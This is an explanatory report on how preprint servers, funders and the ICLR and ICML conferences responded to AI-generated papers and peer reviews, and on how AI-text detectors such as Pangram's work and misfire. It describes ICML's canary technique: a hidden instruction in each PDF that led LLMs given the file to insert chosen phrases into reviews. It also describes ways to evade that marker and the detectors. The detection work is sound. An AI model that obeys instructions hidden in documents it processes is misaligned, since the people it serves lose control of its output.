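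### October 2025: surveys and position papers

arXiv began with papers that report no new results. Since October 2025, authors of computer-science surveys (another name for literature reviews) and position papers, which argue for a view, have had to get them through peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will post them. An LLM can write a passable survey from abstracts alone, and arXiv complained that most of those it received were little more than annotated bibliographies.

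arXiv also maintained that the rule was not really new. Surveys and position papers had never been on its list of accepted types, and moderators had let them in at their discretion, as The Decoder explains. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology. If other subjects see similar waves of AI-generated surveys, arXiv may extend the rule to them.

The AI researcher Stephen Casper objected that the rule hurts young and poorly connected researchers. A survey takes reading and thought but no laboratory or large computing budget, so it is one of the few substantial kinds of paper that a student can write without much support. A well-known professor can email an unpublished survey to colleagues and expect them to read it, whereas a student may need arXiv to be noticed. Surveys were never officially welcome, but arXiv had been posting them, so the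 rule is still a loss for students.

The rule also moves work from arXiv's moderators to referees at journals and conferences. Moderators spend less time on surveys, but two or three referees now have to read each one in full, including the bad ones. Those referees are short of time too, and the total amount of checking may well have gone up. In return, the surveys arXiv posts are better checked.

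### January 2026: endorsement

Until January 2026, a new author could qualify to submit to arXiv with only an academic email address. arXiv now requires an endorsement from an existing author, according to Gault. An academic address shows that someone works or studies at a university, which is weak evidence that they can do research in a given field. An endorser is likely to know more about the new author's ability, and has some reason not to vouch for nonsense.

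Endorsement is hardest to get for people who know no one on arXiv. A doctoral student in a busy department can ask a supervisor, but someone at a small college or outside academia may have to write to strangers, who have little to gain from replying. Authors also need endorsement only once, so it can keep out a newcomer with a single good paper but doesn't stop an established author who starts submitting five weak papers a month.

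### May 2026: a year's suspension

In mid-May 2026 arXiv announced that it would ban authors for a year over hallucinated references, which are references made up by an LLM, and other plain signs of unchecked AI output, as reported in Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Such evidence could be an invented reference or a comment the model left in the text, such as an instruction to add the real data.

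arXiv runs detection software that flags suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about any that get through. After the year is up, an author can ask for reinstatement. In some cases arXiv will then require work that has already passed peer review, typically three papers, before it lifts all restrictions.

The rule targets carelessness more than AI use. Someone who submits a paper that still contains a note to insert real data has shown that they did not read it, so readers have no reason to trust the rest. An author who wrote every word with an LLM and checked it all would not be penalized. The high standard of proof also protects people from being barred for a year because a detector wrongly flagged their prose.

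Careful cheats can also escape the ban. Google's paper-writing system already checks its own references, and anyone can delete a stray comment before submitting. As such tools spread, the ban will catch a smaller share of bad papers. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) liked the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. One critic, quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026), said arXiv is in an awkward position because its stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely, and it never promised to check their quality.

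Sigurðsson had a more limited aim. In a post that Economist Writing Every Day reproduces, he wrote that the penalty is largely meant to stop beginners and bad actors from trying again and again, and that people do not see what arXiv rejects, some of which is egregious. Before the ban, a rejected author could resubmit without penalty, and a moderator had to look at the paper each time. A ban that catches only blatant cases could still save moderators a good deal of time.

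The main risk to honest researchers comes from their co-authors. arXiv normally holds everyone on a paper responsible for all of it, so a chemist might be barred from submitting for a year because a colleague pasted in an invented citation. But this responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be listed, and some submitters have added whole collaborations without telling them. If one member of a team of thousands posts a bad paper, arXiv will leave the main penalty to the collaboration, though it may still suspend that member.

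### October 2026: two submissions a month

The cap took effect on October 1, 2026, the day arXiv announced it. Boboris says that before AI there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrict the few people far above it. Nobody now knows what a reasonable rate is for an author who uses advanced AI. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works that out and improves its moderation tools.

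arXiv's own wording leaves some doubt about whom the cap binds, because it refers to "each author" in one place and "submitters" in another. The questions and answers published with the announcement settle the matter. According to Avasthi, who goes through them, only the person who submits the paper uses up an allowance. 闻乐 gives the example of a paper with five authors, where the other four keep their full allowance for the month. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) reads the rule the same way.

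Rejected papers count toward the two-paper limit because moderators have spent time on them, but papers that authors withdraw before arXiv announces them do not. The limit covers all subjects combined, so authors cannot submit more by switching categories. It has no exception for conference deadlines. A limit of three active submissions at a time, in force since 2024, still applies. Revised versions of papers already on arXiv have a separate, looser limit that begins only after the fifth version.

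Because the cap applies only to the person who submits, co-authors can easily get around it by taking turns. Four of them can post eight papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers, can do the same. arXiv advises co-authors to agree on who will submit.

A cap on every listed author would be harder to evade, but it would not work in some fields. A physicist on a large CERN experiment may be listed on more than two papers a month without having drafted any. Under such a cap, the collaboration would have to drop names or stop posting. arXiv's version therefore restricts people who write alone the most, including anyone using an LLM to produce papers single-handed, as well as mathematicians and others in fields with many sole authors.

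Avasthi also lists honest people whom the limit will affect, such as a student posting several thesis chapters or a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work. The laboratory can usually divide the submissions among its members, but the student may have nobody to share them with. Her argument about rejected papers is stronger. When a moderator mistakenly rejects a paper, the author now loses half of a month's allowance, which gives someone with an unusual paper a reason not to submit it.

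### What October's record can show

In October 2026, the cap's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but only about 1% more per day, because October is a day longer.

The cap did not reduce submissions, and it was never likely to, because it stops only a person's third and later papers in a month and does not limit how many people submit. About 20,000 people submitting two papers each would match September's total.

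Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people each submitted eight papers a month. Their 4,000 papers would be about a tenth of September's total. If they all kept to two a month, arXiv would receive 3,000 fewer papers, a cut of about 7%. If each found one co-author with an unused allowance, the cut would shrink to 2,000, and with three such co-authors it would disappear.

Whether there was a cut of that size depends on how many papers would have arrived without the cap. Growth at the average pace of the previous two years would have brought about 41,500, slightly fewer than arXiv received, which suggests that the cap had no effect. But October is usually a busy month, and earlier Octobers have also set records. In 2024 submissions rose around 17%, from 20,569 in September to about 24,000 in October. The same percentage rise in 2026 would have brought about 47,000, some 5,000 more than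 arXiv received, which suggests that the cap worked rather well. One earlier year is not enough to settle which comparison is right.

arXiv gave no advance notice, so authors could not have rushed to submit in September and made October look low by comparison. November's total would be useful as a second month of data, but no news report seems to have given it yet.

Monthly submission totals, even over a long period, would not show whether moderators' work has become easier. Gault reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so other people's papers could wait days or weeks. If the cap stopped 2,000 of the worst papers and 3,000 good ones took their place, the total would rise while the moderators' work became easier. arXiv could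 show whether moderators are better off by publishing how many people submit more than one paper a month, what share of papers moderators reject, and how long a typical paper waits.

The earlier rules are just as hard to judge. Total submissions rose after each one, but nobody seems to have published a count of computer-science surveys before and after October 2025, or of first-time authors before and after January 2026. In July, two months after the suspension rule, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held for closer review had risen even faster. These increases could mean that bad papers kept coming or that arXiv had become better at catching them.

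### Should arXiv limit everyone?

Avasthi makes the fullest case against the cap. She argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should deal with them and leave everyone else alone. Her deeper objection is to limiting how much science becomes public each month by how much time volunteers have. She argues that researchers who use AI well may soon get from a question to a result in days, and that they will reach the limit first. She also thinks preprint servers should welcome small pieces of work, such as a negative result or a single figure with its data, which arXiv seems to discourage by complaining about thin papers.

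arXiv did have a targeted remedy before October, since moderators could limit individual authors at their discretion, and it can still impose tighter limits on particular people. But someone has to examine each case and deal with the author's objections, which takes the very time that arXiv is short of. A fixed number costs almost nothing to apply. It also spares moderators from having to decide whether an LLM wrote a paper.

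Removing the cap wouldn't fix the shortage of moderation capacity either. When more papers arrive than moderators can handle, an author with one careful paper has to wait behind someone else's ten. A cap shifts some of that delay onto the people who submit most, which seems fairer, at least for a few months. Avasthi's argument is stronger over the longer term, because arXiv has set no conditions for lifting the cap.

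Avasthi would rather have arXiv build better tools. Authors would attach raw data, code and a record of how they used AI, and papers with all three would move through quickly. Software would check whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data and whether the methods support the claims. Because these checks would test validity, they would treat sound AI-written papers better than a cap does. They would work best for computational research, since theoretical papers have no data to attach. A fraudster can also use an LLM to invent a dataset as well as a paper, although she expects convincing fakes to be much harder to produce in bulk.

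Sigurðsson says there are plenty of possible tools, and the hard part is testing and deploying them. They also go out of date quickly as AI improves and authors adapt. This is a good reason for a stopgap, but it also suggests the stopgap could last a long time.

Cutts is more willing to see publication slow down for its own sake. She compares the cap to a pen-pal app whose delay on each message led her to write fewer, more careful letters. arXiv similarly hopes that authors with two slots will send their best work. They might equally send whatever is ready, and there is no evidence yet either way.

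### SocArXiv and the National Institutes of Health

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, now requires submitting authors to have an ORCID, a free identifier that links a researcher's name to their publications. This makes it harder to submit under many invented names, but it is a much lower barrier than arXiv's endorsement requirement because anyone can register for an ORCID.

In November 2025 SocArXiv also stopped taking papers about AI for around three months. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), writes that moderators turned away papers that proposed or tested AI models or theorised about the future of AI, but accepted some empirical studies of AI in society case by case. He wanted to relieve the moderators, gain time to write a policy, and encourage these authors to find other outlets. arXiv was the obvious outlet for many of them, so the pause may have shifted some work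 from SocArXiv's volunteer moderators to arXiv's.

A ban by topic is quick to apply, but it excludes good papers along with bad ones, and SocArXiv was right to make its ban temporary. The effect is hard to see in the annual figures because the ban covered only the last weeks of 2025. SocArXiv accepted 3,162 papers that year, 20% more than in 2024. Its rejection rate had also risen a great deal, so the number of accepted papers understates the moderators' work.

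Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, has accepted no more than six grant applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. An application with several leaders counts against each of them, so colleagues cannot get around the limit by taking turns. The NIH acted after seeing some researchers submit very large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round, possibly with the help of AI.

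The NIH can count this way because each application names only a few leaders, and the NIH must identify them before paying them. Its limit is also easier on honest applicants, few of whom ever submitted more than six applications a year. arXiv cannot copy the rule directly because some physics papers list thousands of authors, but it could ask each paper to name one or two lead authors and count those. Paper mills could still invent or borrow lead authors, so the rule would work only if arXiv checked their identities.

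## AI-written peer reviews at ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026

arXiv's moderators only look a paper over, but a machine-learning conference promises its authors several full reviews. In November 2025 a company that sells AI-text detectors reported that LLMs had written about a fifth of the reviews at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Four months later the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers because reviewers listed on them had used LLMs after agreeing not to.

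### How the conferences find reviewers

Computer scientists publish much of their finished work at conferences, and a paper at ICLR or ICML can count for as much as a journal article. At ICML, reviewers state their expertise and bid on the papers they would like to review, and the organisers then assign the papers. Each paper gets about four reviews, which include comments, a score and the reviewer's stated confidence. The authors reply, the reviewers may change their scores, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommends a decision.

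*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. In the main track, about 17,300 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, an average of more than five each. ICLR gave its 2026 reviewers five papers each and two weeks to review them, according to a *Nature* article summarised in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*. At the usual estimate of six hours per review, five reviews take 30 hours of unpaid work on top of a job or a degree.

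Both conferences get enough reviewers only by making authors review. Authors must name a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" for every paper they submit to ICML, and anyone who submits four or more papers must review or help to organise, with some exceptions. People who neglect these duties can have all their papers rejected. At ICLR 2026, authors with three or more papers had to review at least six.

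Compulsory reviewing makes the number of reviewers grow with the number of papers, and it makes authors do some of the reviewing their submissions create. It also brings in people who would otherwise have declined for lack of time or interest. Organisers can immediately see when a review is missing, but they can't easily tell whether the reviewer read the paper. Authors who want to protect their submissions therefore have a strong reason to submit a review, which an LLM makes easy, and a much weaker reason to write a good one.

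ICML also tries to reward good reviewing by giving the top quarter of reviewers free registration. But area chairs are busy too, and they may judge reviews partly by appearance. Kim and colleagues found that area chairs gave longer reviews higher marks, and LLMs are good at writing long reviews.

The burden also falls unevenly. ICLR later calculated that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Other people had to review those papers as well as their share of the rest.

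### The ICLR 2026 screening

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that LLMs had written some of the reviews of his ICLR submission. He offered a bounty on social media to anyone who would screen the whole conference for AI-written text, and Pangram, an AI-detection company, accepted. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, so Pangram could run its software on 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews.

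Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that the software classed 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI in more than half. The papers contained less AI text. About 61% were mostly human-written, and only 9% were more than half AI-written. Plagiarism Today suggests this is likely because researchers choose to write papers and set their own timetable, whereas reviewing is an obligation with a tight deadline.

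Pangram sells detectors and benefits from alarming figures, but it also ran the same software on more than 10,000 reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The software labeled none of them fully AI-generated and only 12 AI-edited. Misclassified ordinary human prose therefore cannot explain much of the 21%.

The check is less informative about reviews that a person and an LLM wrote together. If a reviewer reads a paper closely, makes notes and has an LLM turn them into paragraphs, the software could classify the review as fully AI-generated, even though every judgement in it came from the reviewer.

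### How the AI-written reviews differed

Fully AI-generated reviews were much longer than the rest, and their scores were slightly higher, averaging 4.4 against 4.1 for fully human reviews. Emi takes the higher scores as evidence that reviewers were letting the LLM judge the papers, since rewording a review should not change its score. Emi may be right, but the scores could also be higher because reviewers who use LLMs are more generous or know less about the subject.

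Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied review scores from earlier conferences. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, LLM-aided reviews scored human-written papers about 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-aided papers about 0.63 points higher. After accounting for paper quality, the researchers found that LLM-aided reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and that more of the LLM-aided papers were weak, which made the reviews appear to favour machine-written text.

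They also had LLMs write reviews with no human involvement. The ratings in those reviews were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad ones. Ratings from human reviewers who used an LLM had this problem much less, so it matters a great deal how much of the judging a reviewer leaves to the LLM.

Other findings on scores are less clear. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate for ICLR 2024 in which the AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that some earlier analyses suggested AI-generated reviews were harsher. Any general tendency to leniency is probably small.

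On human-written papers, Sharma and colleagues found that reviewers' stated confidence averaged 3.61 out of 5 in LLM-aided reviews and 3.66 in the others. This small gap is consistent with an earlier estimate that low-confidence reviews contain more LLM text, perhaps because people turn to an LLM when they are unsure of a subject.

The AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026 also resembled one another more than the other reviews did. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, converted every review to a list of numbers representing its content and wording, and measured how similar the reviews of different papers were. The average similarity was slightly higher among fully AI-generated reviews (0.486) than among the rest (0.467). The difference was much larger when the researchers had LLMs review 60 of the papers. One model used the phrase "how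 does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%. A question that suits almost any paper gives its authors little help, and a second reviewer who repeats it adds almost nothing.

The evidence on errors consists mainly of examples that authors posted online. One reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the LLM had failed to read the figures. Another wrongly objected that key information was missing, and the authors withdrew the paper. A third pasted in the LLM's answer, including its opening remarks to the user. These cases show that some reviewers had not checked what they submitted. But people choose such examples because they are bad, and nobody seems to have counted the errors in the 15,899 reviews or compared them with the errors in human-written reviews.

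AI-written reviews can be good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI-generated reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Those reviews came from a planned experiment, though, and an overworked reviewer who pastes a PDF into a chatbot may get something much worse. Submitting authors also complain that the conference promised them a person's judgement. They can ask an LLM for its opinion before they submit, and many probably do.

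### Did the reviews change decisions?

The higher scores in AI-written reviews probably had little effect on average. If one of a paper's four reviews is AI-written and scores it 0.3 points too high, the average rises by less than 0.1, which would matter only to a paper near the borderline. But AI-written reviews could do much more harm to individual papers. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews that Pangram's software classified as entirely AI-generated.

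Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Area chairs may have given the AI reviews less weight, or the AI scores may have distinguished less well between papers. Part of the gap may also exist because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores is less noisy than a single score.

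Nobody has shown how many decisions would have been different without the AI reviews, and a data leak would make this hard to measure at ICLR 2026. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR (2026) restored every score to what it was before the authors replied, froze the discussions and gave each paper a new area chair. It accepted 5,355 of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, and found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was much the same as in earlier years.

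### What ICLR did about them

Under ICLR's 2026 rules, reviewers could use LLMs but had to disclose it, and they were responsible for anything false or misleading in their reviews. A reviewer who had an LLM write a whole review could break the conference's code of ethics, because they would be presenting an opinion that wasn't theirs as their own and might be revealing a confidential paper.

On November 19, 2025, the day after Pangram published its figures, ICLR (2025) announced that reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. The organisers would use detectors only to decide which reviews to look at first. They asked authors to report bad reviews confidentially and supply evidence. Plagiarism Today pointed out that authors have little reason to report a favourable AI-written review, so complaints would mostly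 identify harsh ones.

In March 2026, the ICLR organisers said they had run two detectors on all the reviews and emailed area chairs about those that both classed as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs considered this along with other signs of a poor review, such as extreme brevity. ICLR said it would exclude reviewers who repeatedly submitted low-quality reviews from future committees, but it didn't want to punish people who made reasonable judgements and used an LLM to help with the writing.

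This process checked first whether reviews were AI-generated and then whether they were valid, and it treated good AI-assisted reviews fairly. It also gave area chairs more to read in a year when their workload was already unusually heavy. ICLR promised in November to report openly on irresponsible reviewers, but its March account omits how many reviewers it removed and how many papers it rejected because of bad reviews, so it is impossible to tell how much the threat achieved.

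### ICML's two sets of rules

In 2025, ICML banned all use of LLMs in reviewing. For 2026, it surveyed its reviewers, found them divided, and set up two policies. Under Policy A, reviewers could not use LLMs, except incidentally in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under Policy B, they could use an LLM to understand a paper and related work, or to polish their own writing. They could not use one to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review.

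For 29% of main-track papers, authors insisted on Policy A, and the rest accepted either policy. Those who insisted on A had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed. Among reviewers, 16% preferred A, 34% preferred B and half had no objection to either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the conference organisers' official account, reports that nobody who strongly preferred B had to work under A. Reviewers who broke Policy A's ban had therefore agreed to it.

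### The hidden marker

To catch reviewers who used LLMs, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF to include two particular phrases in the review. A person reading the paper would not see the instruction, but an LLM given the file would. The organisers drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review of that paper, the reviewer had almost certainly given the file to an LLM and used its answer.

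The organisers found and deleted 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. Fifty-one of these reviewers had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, so ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the committee. Of the 506, 398 were the reciprocal reviewers of papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2% of all submissions.

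Finding the organisers' chosen phrases in a review is much firmer evidence of LLM use than a judgement of its style. A detector estimates how closely a text resembles typical LLM output, but some people write that way, and others have an LLM polish a review they wrote themselves. Because the organisers chose the phrases, they could calculate the chance of a coincidence without knowing how reviewers write. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 1 in 10,000. Someone also read each flagged review, in case the reviewer was merely commenting on the hidden instruction.

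The marker is evidence that a reviewer broke a promise, but it does not measure the quality of the review, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Rejecting papers as a penalty also punished co-authors for what one colleague had done, as arXiv's suspension rule can. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so their reviewers' work was wasted. Area chairs also had to find replacements for the deleted reviews.

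### What the marker missed

The organisers expected to catch only the most careless rule-breakers. A reviewer could find the instruction and remove it, or edit the phrases out of the answer. Some LLMs ignored the instruction, although most of those the organisers tested followed it more than 80% of the time. Policy A also prohibited using an LLM to polish a finished review, but the marker could not catch this if the reviewer never gave the LLM the PDF. Hundreds of reviewers were still caught, even though the method was public for almost the whole reviewing period.

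Kim and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, measured LLM use in two other ways. They surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, after reviewing had ended, and ran Pangram's detector on about 1,000 reviews by people they had randomly assigned to a policy.

| Measure of LLM use | Policy A (no LLMs) | Policy B (limited use) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
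| Reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews the detector classed as AI-generated or mixed | 52% | 65% |

The true rate of rule-breaking under Policy A was clearly much higher than 1.5%, but the figures in the table are not enough to determine it. The survey's 1,486 respondents chose to take part, and it excluded reviewers whom the marker had caught. Some people will not have admitted breaking the rule, even anonymously. The detector, on the other hand, may have counted reviews that people wrote themselves and corrected with an ordinary grammar tool. The measures also cover different acts, since the most common use of LLMs in the survey was polishing the reviewer's own text.

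Reviewers also broke Policy B, and 36.5% of those under it admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking the LLM for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. People who thought their use might have been inappropriate often blamed their review load, the deadline, or uncertainty about what was allowed. One said the LLM may have led them to change their final judgement.

The organisers also ran a randomised experiment on the two policies. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved a random tenth to Policy A. ICML accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On 940 papers that had reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.002 on a six-point scale.

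This is good evidence that allowing limited LLM help made little difference to what ICML accepted. It is much weaker evidence that AI-written reviews are harmless, because many reviewers in both groups used LLMs. The share of reviews detected as AI-written differed by only about 13 percentage points between the groups. Even if each additional AI-written review scored a paper 0.3 points too high, the group averages would differ by about 0.04, which is less than the experiment's margin of error of about 0.07.

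Many survey respondents doubted that any conference could enforce such rules. Some said the marker was already obsolete and wanted ICML to punish bad reviews regardless of how they were written. Others thought a total ban was the only safe rule, because reviewers allowed to use an LLM for small tasks would be tempted to have it do everything. Another suggestion was for the conference to supply an approved LLM and log how reviewers used it.

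### ICLR 2027

ICLR has since adopted a version of that last idea. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a reviewer who uses an LLM to write or edit any part of a review must also submit an assessment written without one, along with their prompts and the LLM's replies. The authors do not see this material, but senior organisers may compare it with the final review. If the assessment and the review differ substantially, or if an LLM also wrote the assessment, ICLR may reject all of the reviewer's papers.

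The comparison would show whether the LLM changed the reviewer's judgement, which neither a detector nor ICML's marker can do. But it depends on reviewers being honest about their first assessment, and a reviewer willing to have an LLM write the review could also have it write rough notes. The rule also makes using an LLM more work, and ICLR encourages reviewers to submit their own words instead. No results from the new rule are known yet.

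The organisers of ICLR 2027 will have far more reviews to check. Hiemstra (2026) put submissions at 60,000, about three times the previous year's number and more than in all earlier years combined. This figure is rounded and second-hand, and ICLR will reject some papers without review. At the 2026 rates, reviewing all 60,000 would require about 234,000 reviews and 55,500 reviewers, compared with 18,054 reviewers in 2026.

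ICLR tried to limit the number of submissions. Each person may be an author on at most 20, and on only one where no author is qualified to review. The second limit ties submissions more closely to the supply of reviewers, but it also gives newcomers a reason to add an established researcher as an author who did none of the work. ICLR has asked people to report offers of such arrangements.

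## Detectors, watermarks and disclosure: finding out who wrote a text

The screening of ICLR's reviews relied on software that judges from style whether an LLM wrote a text. The best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. But when few of the texts are AI-generated, even rare mistakes can make up a large share of the accusations. Watermarks and disclosure rules avoid this problem but have achieved much less so far.

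### How a trained detector works

Early detectors measured how predictable a text was. An LLM tends to choose likely next words, so these detectors treated predictable text as AI-written. Pangram, the company that screened ICLR, explains that people often write predictably too. Famous documents also appear many times in LLMs' training data, so LLMs can predict every word of them. As a result, these detectors have classed the Bible and the Declaration of Independence as AI-written.

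Pangram's detector is a classifier, a neural network trained on labelled examples to sort texts. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company trained an early version.

1. The company collected about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, when almost nobody was publishing LLM text.
2. For each human text it trained on, it had an LLM write a double on the same subject and of similar length and tone. The network could not tell the two apart by topic, so it had to learn differences in style.
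3. It trained the network on these pairs. Most were easy, and the network soon stopped improving.
4. It ran the partly trained network on the rest of the human texts, picked out the ones that the network wrongly labelled as AI-written, made doubles of those too, and trained on the harder pairs. This step reduces the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI-written.

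For a new text, the network gives a probability that it is AI-generated, and the detector labels it as such if the probability is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations and more missed AI text. According to NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference that has used the software, the detector cuts a long document such as a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and labels each one whose probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows labelled. A score of 100% therefore means that the software found substantial signs of AI in every window, which is possible even if a person wrote many of the sentences.

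A yes-or-no label works badly for text that a person wrote and an LLM edited. Such text is very common, and about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to change the user's own text, according to a study cited in *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025). *EditLens*
introduced the graded detector that Pangram later used on the ICLR reviews. Thai and colleagues gave LLMs human-written texts with 303 different editing instructions, from correcting mistakes to adding detail, and measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One of the measures counts how many phrases in the new version closely match a phrase in the old one. They then trained a network to estimate this difference from the edited version alone, because conference organizers don't have the original.

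The result is a score from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose which scores count as "edited". *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used one version of the detector with cut-offs at 0.16 and 0.63. For the ICLR reviews, Pangram used five bands, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. In Thai and colleagues' own tests, the detector sorted about 90% of texts correctly into human, edited and AI-generated, and did somewhat worse on a kind of text and an LLM not in the training data. A label in the middle of the scale is therefore much weaker evidence than one at either end.

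### Tests on text that people certainly wrote

The simplest way to measure false positives is to run a detector on text from before ChatGPT. Emi reports that Pangram's detector, run on ICLR's 2022 reviews, labelled none fully AI-generated, about 1 in 10,000 heavily edited, 1 in 5,000 moderately edited and 1 in 1,000 lightly edited. This was the maker's own test, but it used the right kind of text, and others can repeat it. With no errors in more than 10,000 reviews, the true false-positive rate for the "fully AI-generated" label is probably below 1 in 3,000.

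Independent tests broadly agree that Pangram's detector rarely flags human writing. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared several detectors and suggested that institutions cap false positives, for instance at 0.5% of human writing. They found that only Pangram's detector performed well enough for such a policy on text from all four LLMs they tried, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested Pangram's detector on 495 passages by 99 authors, all from before 2022, and it flagged none. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle got the same result for 278 student responses. In November, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reported a false-positive rate of 0.00% for a newer version, which caught 96.7% of fully AI-generated documents.

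Small tests like these can expose a bad detector, but they can't measure a very low error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 human text in 200 would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 495 of Epoch AI's passages right. Only 165 of the passages were scientific, and it would have a 44% chance of a perfect result on those.

False positive rates also vary widely between detectors. Epoch AI found that a competitor, Originality.ai, flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, 16 of them fiction. In a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, some detectors made no mistakes on human writing and others got every text wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Institutions can also make a good detector unreliable by reading too much into its results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*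 (2026) ran two detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives when it counted only the label "AI", but many more when it also counted "mixed".

Some individual results don't fit well with the good averages. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, ran Melville's novel through Pangram's detector in blocks, and the detector labelled 44% of it AI-written. The essayist deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, spliced human and LLM writing together dozens of times and always got a result of 100% human or 100% AI. Both writers were looking for failures, and their tests were informal, so the results reveal little about how often the detector fails. But they suggest that an error rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another, and that the detector may not recognise a mixture of human and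 LLM writing.

Writers whose first language isn't English have had the most reason to worry about false positives. An early study found that detectors wrongly flagged many of their essays, perhaps because the language was simple. Emi and Spero reported that their detector produced no false positives on the 91 essays from that study or on 3,907 others by school pupils learning English, and a rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. If the maker's figures hold up, they largely resolve the problem for this detector. They don't help someone who writes a paper unaided and then has an LLM correct the English, since the finished text does contain the LLM's wording.

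People who try to avoid detection can often succeed. Even Pangram's detector missed a quarter of the scientific passages that Epoch AI had LLMs write in the style of particular authors.

### How a small error rate can produce many false accusations

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that Pangram's detector wrongly flagged 1 human text in 200, the cap in the Chicago example, though its measured rate on reviews is much lower. Pangram's screening of ICLR 2026 classed 199 submitted papers as fully AI-generated, in addition to the 15,899 reviews.

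| | Reviews | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Texts screened | 75,800 | 19,490 |
| Flagged as fully AI-generated | 15,899 | 199 |
| False positives at 1 in 200 | about 380 | about 97 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 2% | about half |
| False positives at 1 in 10,000 | about 8 | about 2 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 0.05% | 1% |

The figure of 380 is slightly too high, because only human-written reviews can be false positives. Correcting for this gives about 300, still about 2% of the flags.

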